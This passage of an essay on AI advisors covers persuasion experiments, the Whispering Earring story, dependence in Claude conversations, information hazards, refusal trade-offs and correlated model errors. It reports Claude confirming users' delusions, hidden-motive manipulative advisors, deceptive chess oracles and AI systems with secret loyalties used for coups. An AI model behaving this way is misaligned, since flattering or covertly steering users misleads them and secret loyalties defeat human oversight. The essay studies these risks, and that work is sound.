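The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward, they made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's average.

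The AI seems to win mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But this correlation comes from few groups, and the restriction changed speed, length and content together, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

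The truth of the claims mattered much less. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Some of the same researchers had reported in *Science* in 2025 that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, however, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An AI can therefore be both persuasive and accurate, but its listeners can't be relied on to keep it accurate.

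In a fourth experiment, people talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments, who had typically taken part ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But people may consult an advisor every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

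These were also text conversations between strangers, and the participants were paid to pay attention. Canvassers might do better face to face, and a patient's own doctor has more authority than a stranger. Changing someone's mind is also not always bad. If 37 accurate claims persuade an official that a vaccine is safe, she is better informed than before.

She would probably find 37 claims just as convincing if several were wrong. In these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to argue. A well-intentioned advisor takes no side, but if it honestly overestimates how well a vaccine works, it can defend its mistake with just as much detail. Forcing the advisor to answer briefly and slowly would remove much of this advantage, but would also make it harder for it to mention all the side effects of a complicated plan.

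### The earring that is always right

Better accuracy would help with the problems of both flattery and persuasion. The short story "The Whispering Earring", which the blogger Scott Alexander posted as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), is about what would happen if an advisor were perfectly accurate.

The earring whispers advice that always begins "Better for you if you", and it is never wrong. It tells its wearer what will make her happiest, even if that means doing a careless job at work and going home to bed, and it pursues no aim of its own. At first it advises only on major decisions, and later on breakfast and bedtime too. Finally it hisses and clicks instructions for individual muscles, and the wearer follows them without thinking. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. When priests prepare dead wearers for burial, they find that the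 parts of the brain used for thought have wasted away, while those used for reflexes have grown.

The earring's first piece of advice is always to take it off. A sage who learns all this has the earring locked in a vault.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* disputes the story's usual moral, that people shouldn't hand their agency to an optimizer that seems benevolent. The argument for that moral is that each decision goes better when the wearer obeys the earring, but obeying gradually replaces deciding, until nobody is left who weighs the options. If directing your own life is part of what makes it good, the wearer has lost something that success can't replace.

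One reader of the story replied that she wouldn't care who was living the life, as long as somebody was living a rich and happy one. Alexander asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that eats her brain, takes over her goals and then lives much the same life, only better. Most people would presumably refuse, which suggests that they want to live the life themselves. But the worm kills its host, and it is less clear that the earring does. A commenter on *sadly the whispering earring*, a later discussion, points out that wearers go on behaving like their former selves. A commenter on *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* argues, however, that a device that makes better decisions than you would have made is not a copy of you.

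The story also specifies more than it needs to. If the earring is never wrong, the wearer would be better off without it, because the earring says so. In the chronicles, every wearer who disobeyed the earring regretted it. Taken literally, that includes everyone who ignored this advice and kept it on, though the story never shows their regret.

Some readers thought the shriveled brains made the choice too easy. One of them proposed glasses that make bad choices look unappealing, so that junk food tastes stale and swindlers look like swindlers. The wearer can adjust the strength of the effect with a knob. It's much harder to say at what setting the glasses take something away, because the wearer still seems to make every choice. Another reader would wear the earring one or two days a week and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice he couldn't see the reason for. That would protect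 him from becoming a puppet, but he would also have to reject good advice he couldn't understand, which is where a superintelligent advisor would be most useful.

### When relying on an expert is sensible

People rely on experts all the time. Few patients could choose their own medication, and a driver who follows GPS directions still controls her life even if she can't navigate by the stars. Sharma and colleagues, who also use the example of navigating by the stars, don't think deference is bad in itself. They think losing a skill disempowers someone only if that person needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

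The comparison with doctors supports modest reliance better than it supports the earring. Doctors advise on health, not on decisions such as whom to marry. Patients can ask for a second opinion, medical training includes ethics, and the profession treats the patient's right to choose as a basic principle. Sharma and colleagues point out that these protections exist because a doctor's control over treatment and information could otherwise harm patients.

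Loss of skill is not always a good reason to refuse help either. Suppose an official makes the right decision 70% of the time by herself, and an oracle is right 90% of the time. After years of following the oracle, she is right only 50% of the time without it. If the oracle is unavailable for a fraction $u$ of her decisions, she makes the right one with probability

$$0.9(1-u)+0.5u.$$

This stays above 70% as long as the oracle is available at least half the time. With these invented numbers, she should use the oracle and accept the loss.

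The answer changes if her job is to catch the oracle's mistakes. While she has her skills, she might catch half of them, raising their combined accuracy from 90% to 95%. Once she has lost those skills, she catches none, and their accuracy falls back to 90%. The loss goes unnoticed while the oracle is right, and it matters most when the oracle makes a rare and serious error.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues measured a loss of this kind among doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopies. The system points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centers introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of patients. A few months afterward, they found one in about 22% of the patients they examined without it. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a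 change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also didn't measure how well the doctors did with the system switched on.

### Dependence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, ran the only large study of how people hand their decisions to a chatbot. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to process the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

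The ratings cover three kinds of risk. A conversation might leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with Claude's, or have Claude take over actions that ought to express the user's values. For example, if a person is deciding whether to support a development project in a forest, Claude might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, talk her out of caring about it, or write a public comment for her that doesn't reflect what she thinks.

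Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases a day. The other two kinds each had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe risks occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and less than 1% on software.

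Claude mostly contributed to false beliefs by agreeing with users' claims rather than inventing its own. Users said that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, Claude confirmed it, and the users built on its answers. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives, with instructions on when to send them. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to what Claude gave them.

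A few conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% the user appeared to have acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. The earring's wearers don't regret following its advice either, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an advisor is helping people.

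These rates probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude. They also don't show how a person changes over months, because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately. On the other hand, a conversation rated as risky may not lead to harm, and the ratings contain errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is a large error on a four-level scale. In users' feedback, moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this reflects a change in Claude, in its users, or in which users chose to give feedback.

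### Telling a friend from an enemy

People might protect themselves if they could recognize an advisor that was working against them. The vault owners in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* needed to find out what information their AI had. A user with an unfamiliar advisor also needs to find out its goals.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people made financial and emotional decisions with help from an AI that was either neutral or secretly manipulative. Most people with a manipulative advisor considered it helpful (76% to 87%, compared with 87% to 98% of those with a neutral one). In the financial decisions, 13% of people with one manipulative version and 29% with another mentioned signs of a hidden motive. In the emotional decisions, 8% and 10% did. Nobody had asked them about motives, so more may have been suspicious.

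*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying the problem in chess, where machines already far outplay humans. Before a game, the player would randomly get either an oracle that tries to help them win or one that tries to make them lose. The player would know the odds but not which oracle they had. They would choose a move, hear the oracle's advice, and then either keep their move or switch to one the oracle suggested.

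At first all the players would be AIs, because training would take millions of games. Researchers could then see how high the chance of the oracle being friendly must be before its advice is worth hearing. If players ignored oracles below a threshold of 40%, that would be worse news for people who hope to use a superintelligent oracle than a threshold of 20%.

Sometimes even a probable enemy is worth obeying. Suppose a prize is behind one of $N$ doors. A friendly oracle names the right door, and a hostile one names a wrong door. If the oracle is friendly with probability $p$, the player who follows its advice wins with probability $p$, while one who picks some other door wins with probability

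$$\frac{1-p}{N-1}.$$

Following the advice is better whenever $p$ is greater than $1/N$. With 100 doors, a 2% chance that the oracle is friendly is enough. Such a small chance is enough because every wrong door is equally bad. A player in a hopeless chess position is in much the same situation, and so perhaps is a patient whom no known treatment can save. Health officials are in a different situation, because a hostile oracle's vaccine could be far worse than no vaccine.

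A hostile chess oracle needs to recommend moves that look good to a human and turn out badly later, because the player would stop listening if the moves were obviously terrible. It therefore has to understand human psychology as well as chess. A friendly oracle may have to recommend weaker moves that the player can understand, because the best moves can look strange and a hostile oracle can copy anything it says.

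Chess players on LessWrong later tried a version of this idea with human advisors, though Miller and colleagues didn't build the oracles themselves. In the game that *Deception Chess* describes, a weak player called Alex played a computer with the help of three stronger players. One of them was honest, and the other two wanted him to lose. Alex knew this, but he didn't know which one was honest.

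Alex beat the computer. Afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that the honest advisor was Aphyer, the pseudonym of one of the deceivers. Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust with good advice and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. At one point Aphyer made up a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to talk him out of the move all three advisors thought was best. A chess program later showed that the worry was justified, so the lie probably saved Alex from a serious mistake.

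Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and had not tried to test his advisors. He found it much easier to recognize a good move than to come up with one. That is encouraging for people who consult an advisor they can't trust, but it comes from one game with a fairly small gap in skill, and the organizer later wrote that he had arranged only two games. Judging each piece of advice on its merits also takes skill that people may lose by relying on good advice.

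The game also suggests that noticing manipulation is different from resisting it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which warns users about manipulative turns in a conversation, separately records whether people recognize a suspicious turn and whether they still choose what the AI was steering them towards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses an AI with a hidden incentive and asks people what they think the AI was trying to achieve. It then reveals the incentive and has them judge the advice again.

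Near the end, Alex's honest advisor recommended giving up some material to reach a simple, winning position. The others found the idea so suspicious that Alex played something else. The advisor wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked bad. He thought withholding the truth for someone's benefit was very risky, and doubted he could have done it well. A superintelligent advisor might do it very well, and its users would then hear only the advice they were already prepared to believe.

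## True answers that are dangerous to have

Some true answers would let people do enormous harm, which may be a better reason for an advisor to withhold them than its users' reluctance to believe them. An oracle that is honest, obedient and never mistaken could still tell a terrorist how to start an epidemic if he asked.

### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something can be done, as when the world learned in 1945 that nuclear bombs work. An attention hazard arises when someone points out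 which of many known facts are dangerous.

Attention hazards matter a great deal for an oracle. Attackers have many possible ways to do harm and must work out which would succeed, so a ranking of those methods would save them much of the effort, even if they could find every method in a library. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that putting published findings together is much of what an outstanding scientist does. He is answering people who aren't worried about AI advice, who often say that anybody can look the same things up.

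Bostrom thinks the best response to a dangerous fact is often to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers of its own. Secrecy also benefits insiders whose status depends on reading what others can't. Censorship can backfire, as it did with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Even justified exceptions to telling the truth may weaken the general habit. If an oracle sometimes withholds answers for good reasons, its users have some reason to wonder what else it is withholding.

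### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. Bostrom thinks it is by luck that nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce, but the example supposes that anyone could make one from household materials. Szilard would want other physicists to stop publishing, but he could hardly persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out.

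According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, or solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

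A weapon that can destroy one city has to be easy to make before it threatens civilization, because hundreds of people would have to use it, whereas a weapon that can kill billions needs only one small team. Since nobody knows in advance which kind will be invented, persuading people not to want destruction helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would use such weapons might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

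Simple arithmetic shows roughly where such figures come from. Suppose devastation could require anything from one willing person to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people moves it down by about 0.3 of a power of ten, out of six, so the chance of devastation falls by

$$\frac{\log_{10}2}{6}\approx 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. If the range ran only from one to a thousand, the fall would be 10 points.

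### Nielsen's argument

Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology in general. Nielsen thinks it is also the main reason to fear superintelligence, and that the usual debate about whether machines will escape human control distracts from it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will want AI that understands the world as deeply as possible, because such understanding brings enormous benefits.
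2. Deep understanding also brings the power to do harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons.
3. The truths a superintelligence could find may include a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone.
4. Some people would use one. Leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s, were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Many more people want power over others and would take dangerous risks to get it.
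5. Developers can train their own systems to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, open-source groups and others will build or modify systems that don't refuse.
6. Laws and institutions usually adapt to new dangers, but a superintelligence may create dangers faster than they can adapt.
7. So superintelligence could destroy humanity even if people never lose control of it, and aligning individual systems does not remove the danger.

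Nielsen believes that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic who work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. In his account, training on human ratings made chatbots polite enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT then helped start a race to build superintelligence. He still thinks alignment is useful, and compares it to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs it but won't reach the Olympics by lifting weights all day.

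Steve Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's who researches AI safety, objected that one superintelligence might dominate all the others, in which case its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen answered that companies already have every incentive to pay for alignment, so an extra person can do more good elsewhere. Even if Nielsen is right about where an extra person should work, Byrnes could still be right about which danger is greater.

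The third premise is the hardest to assess. Nielsen describes a long exchange with someone he respects who thinks a recipe for ruin is extremely unlikely to exist. Neither could prove his case, and each relied on intuitions from his own field. The fifth premise has better support, but mainly for models that users can download. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Users can't retrain a model this way if they can't download it. Nielsen concedes that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, but he expects cheap ones to follow. How much protection refusals give therefore depends on how long that takes.

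### The dilemma of refusal

Vaccine researchers and terrorists may both want to know how a virus could escape a vaccine. If the oracle answers everyone, it helps the terrorists. If it refuses everyone, the researchers can't prepare for the escape. To do better, it has to weigh one against the other. Let $m$ be the fraction of askers who would misuse the answer, $b$ the benefit when an honest person gets it, and $h$ the harm when a malicious one does. Answering does more good than harm on average if

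$$(1-m)\,b>m\,h.$$

If one asker in 10,000 is malicious, the oracle should answer only if the harm from a malicious asker is less than about 10,000 times the benefit from an honest one. But the harm and benefit aren't facts that the oracle can look up. Someone has to decide how bad a year's delay to a vaccine is compared with a small chance of an epidemic.

This weakens the early argument that people with different values would agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians and communists would probably disagree about which accurate answers it should withhold. Nielsen points out that people already disagree about this. Elon Musk has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe, and armies are unlikely to accept an advisor that keeps military secrets from them.

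Letting the oracle refuse to answer also changes who is in charge. Refusals that operators can switch off offer no protection against a bad operator, but if operators can't switch them off, the oracle's decision stands even when it has misjudged the harm.

A refusal can reveal what it was meant to hide. Suppose an oracle tells users when a procedure for making a poison would fail, but refuses when it would succeed. An attacker can then ask about one procedure after another until the oracle refuses. Designers can prevent this by having the oracle decide whether to refuse from the question alone, but it will then turn away more people who have good reasons to ask.

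Restricted access avoids some of these problems by letting only approved people ask certain questions. Bostrom suggests similar measures for biology, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. In the inequality above, vetting lowers $m$. If it reduces the malicious fraction from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the oracle can answer questions whose misuse would be about 100 times worse. But honest outsiders go without the answers, and whoever does the vetting gains power over everyone else. Bostrom expects screening to help most in the first years of a dangerous technology, while few people have the skill to use it.

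### The question nobody asks

Vetting doesn't help if a trustworthy user overlooks the danger. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a LessWrong essay, describes someone who asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he publishes it, and the world gets clean power. He never asks whether anyone could turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have told him that it was easy, but had no reason to mention it unasked. People soon find out for themselves, and he can't take the plans back.

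The essay argues that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions, because people want a powerful AI precisely for problems they don't fully understand. In the comments, the essay's author compares this with an airplane that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, placed side by side. Pilots kept pulling up the wheels when landing, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. Without such a fix, which a designer has to get right only once, users have to avoid the mistake every time.

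One commenter thought this too pessimistic, because accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people have learned from their mistakes. If the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds 2%. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, the total reaches about 63% over a century. The commenter's optimism is reasonable for accidents that people can survive and study, but less so for a published design that can't be withdrawn, because the first accident may be the disaster.

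Experts can also fail to ask the right question. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the test to illustrate technologies with a hidden risk, where everyone involved could agree to go ahead and still be wrong.

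A model that only predicts text might be especially likely to leave out the warning. Another commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* asks readers to suppose that every easy fusion generator can become a bomb, and that 99% of the people who invent one notice this and keep quiet. Only the 1% who miss the danger publish, so a model asked to continue an article on how to build a generator would predict what one of those inventors would write.

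The obvious remedy is for the advisor to mention serious side effects without being asked. To do that, it must know which effects people would consider serious, so it needs some of the values that a genie needs to carry out a wish. One commenter proposes that it help only when it is confident that users understand the consequences of their requests. But this runs into Szilard's problem again, because telling someone that his generator could become a bomb gives him the idea, and he may pass it on while explaining why he isn't publishing. The advisor could quietly offer a safer design instead, if there is one, but then it would be deciding for its users what they ought to know.

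### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

All this assumes that a dangerous answer is enough to make someone dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that together modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

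Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 in one group could use the internet without AI, while the 77 in the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests, so refusals by these filters can't explain the result. The people who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

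The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded, so the trial gave no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain each difference. People in that group also tended to get further before getting stuck. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

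Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells and equipment more easily by watching than by reading. In one task, the models often got details wrong, and a novice may not notice such errors. People who used AI more didn't do noticeably better on the task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main outcome. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even a modest effect could matter if many people try. Suppose 50 people each have an independent 1% chance of carrying out some attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is

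$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39.$$

If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.42, this rises to about 51%. All of these numbers except the 1.42 are invented. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues had done for their participants.

The result applies to the models of mid-2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the study ended. Newer models can complete much longer tasks in METR's tests, but a computer can score those tasks, so the gain doesn't show that newer models are better at teaching hands-on work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI.

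The trial also included only novices. Trained scientists can recognize a bad suggestion and ask a better question, so the same advice may help them more. Nielsen is concerned with systems that can run experiments and act in the physical world, which would supply the skills these novices lacked. The trial therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it is evidence against the idea that a chatbot's answers were enough in 2025 to turn an ordinary person into a capable virologist.

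### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Health officials could also ask the oracle which outbreaks they would fail to contain, and prepare for those first. Nielsen considers this kind of defense the best reply to arguments like his. With help from superintelligent AI, governments can control laboratory equipment, have companies screen orders for genetic material, and rely on the police and intelligence services. People have dealt with thousands of inventions by fixing problems as they came up.

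Nielsen doubts that this will keep working if discoveries come suddenly. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Defense can be expensive even when it works. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. People can live with fire because one fire does limited damage. If a single successful attack could kill billions, defenses only as good as those against fire would be far too weak.

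For dangers that people can defend against, much depends on timing. Let $t_A$ be the time attackers need to turn an answer into an attack, $t_D$ the time defenders need to turn the same answer into working protection, and $g$ the defenders' head start. Protection arrives in time if

$$t_D\le g+t_A.$$

If a vaccine takes 300 days and an attack takes 200, the defenders need a head start of at least 100 days. Restricting access to the oracle can provide one by letting the defenders ask first. A software patch may reach millions of computers in a day, but vaccinating millions of people takes much longer, so a head start that is ample in computer security could be useless in an epidemic.

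By the same reasoning, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that detect outbreaks early. The aim is for protection to arrive before the danger or soon after. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because others will eventually make the same discovery.

No head start is long enough if there is no defense, which Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons. In that case, the surest protection he finds against individuals is to watch everyone. He imagines a "freedom tag" worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI for analysis. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He says little about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and doesn't claim that the hypothesis alone justifies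 such a system. Whoever ran it would also have to be trustworthy.

An advisor's knowledge may help attackers more in some fields and defenders more in others. This depends on how many attacks have to succeed before the damage is unbearable, how quickly protection can reach people, and whether an attack needs something scarce, as nuclear bombs do. Experiments could measure some of this. Hong and colleagues studied only novices attempting laboratory work. A companion trial could give the same models to people who trace outbreaks or screen orders for genetic material, and test whether they improve more than the novices did.

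## One advisor or many

Whether an advisor helps defenders or attackers more also depends on who can consult it and whether they can consult another. People usually imagine a single advisor that knows everything.

### Why no advisor can know everything

The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone claims to have written an oracle that can. A programmer could then write a program that asks the oracle whether that same program will stop, then does the opposite. It runs forever if the oracle answers that it will stop, and stops if the oracle answers that it will run forever, so the oracle is wrong either way.

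A stubborn patient can also make the oracle's forecast wrong by asking whether he will get vaccinated on Monday and then doing the opposite of what it says. The oracle might predict his choice correctly if it doesn't tell him, but no answer it gives him can be right, as with the pandemic forecast that officials acted on.

Other limits are practical. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they ruin a weather forecast. If these errors double every two days, an oracle with instruments a thousand times more precise can forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because errors grow a thousandfold in about 10 doublings ($\log_2 1000\approx 10$).

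The economist Friedrich Hayek described a different limit in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Arguing against central planning, he wrote that much useful knowledge exists only in scattered pieces, held by people who know a particular place and moment. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without them or a planner needing to know why it is scarce. In an epidemic, a nurse may know that her clinic's refrigerator fails on hot days, which may not be recorded in any database.

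An oracle connected to phones and sensors could collect far more information than any planner could in 1945, and it could ask the nurse. But she may not think to mention the refrigerator, and if the oracle's answer will decide her clinic's budget, she has a reason not to be fully truthful. Hayek's argument therefore still applies to an oracle, though it looks weaker than it does against a planning office.

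None of this rules out superintelligence, since chess programs can't examine every possible game either and still beat every human player. But it does mean that even the best advisor will sometimes be wrong, and people who think it knows everything won't check its answers.

### Who owns the best advisor

An advisor with gaps in its knowledge could still give its owners an enormous advantage. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that an oracle would give its makers the means to impose their preferred future on everyone else. Even an oracle without bad motives could do this, just by giving good answers to questions about how to win an election or ruin a competitor.

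Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) worked out the danger in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could replace them. The paper describes three ways AI might help a small group seize power. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. Or a few people could have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

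Some invented numbers show why replacing people matters so much. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004.$$

If AI reduces the number of people to 10, the chance is about 0.90.

An oracle that only answers questions removes less of this protection than an army of agents would, because people still have to carry out its plans. Sole access to its advice is the more serious problem. Plotters who had it could learn whom to approach, what to offer them and which opponents to worry about, while their opponents had no comparable advisor.

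Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits that look for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions that can check one another. The last measure conflicts with the usual advice on dangerous knowledge, which is to let fewer people ask for it. Giving access to the executive, the legislature and the courts might be a reasonable compromise, since it prevents a monopoly without giving everyone access.

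### When everyone hears the same advice

Suppose 1,000 towns each choose their own vaccination plan, and each has a 5% chance of choosing badly. About 50 will, and they can see from their neighbors' results that something is wrong. If all the towns instead follow one benevolent oracle that is wrong only 1% of the time, the average town does better. But in one epidemic out of a hundred, all 1,000 towns follow a bad plan, and they can't detect the mistake by comparing results because no town did anything different.

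Asking more advisors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If $N$ advisors are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same language model. Ten of them were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a prediction market made up of ten was slightly less accurate than one agent by itself.

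Models from different companies can also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the same formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors.

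The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great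 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

The tests may explain some of this. Good models get the easy questions right, so most of their remaining errors are on questions that have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than chance predicts, and it mentions flawed questions as one possible cause.

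Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models to estimate how strongly each question attracts the same mistake, then corrected for it. Among 38 models, shared failures were still above chance after this correction. They also found a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They compressed the text of two models' answers to ordinary open-ended prompts, as a zip file does, and measured how much structure the texts shared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Whether the models' answers differed in meaning made almost no difference to how often they failed together. The study didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models leads to better decisions.

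Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models to judge whether answers were correct, and its best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06%.

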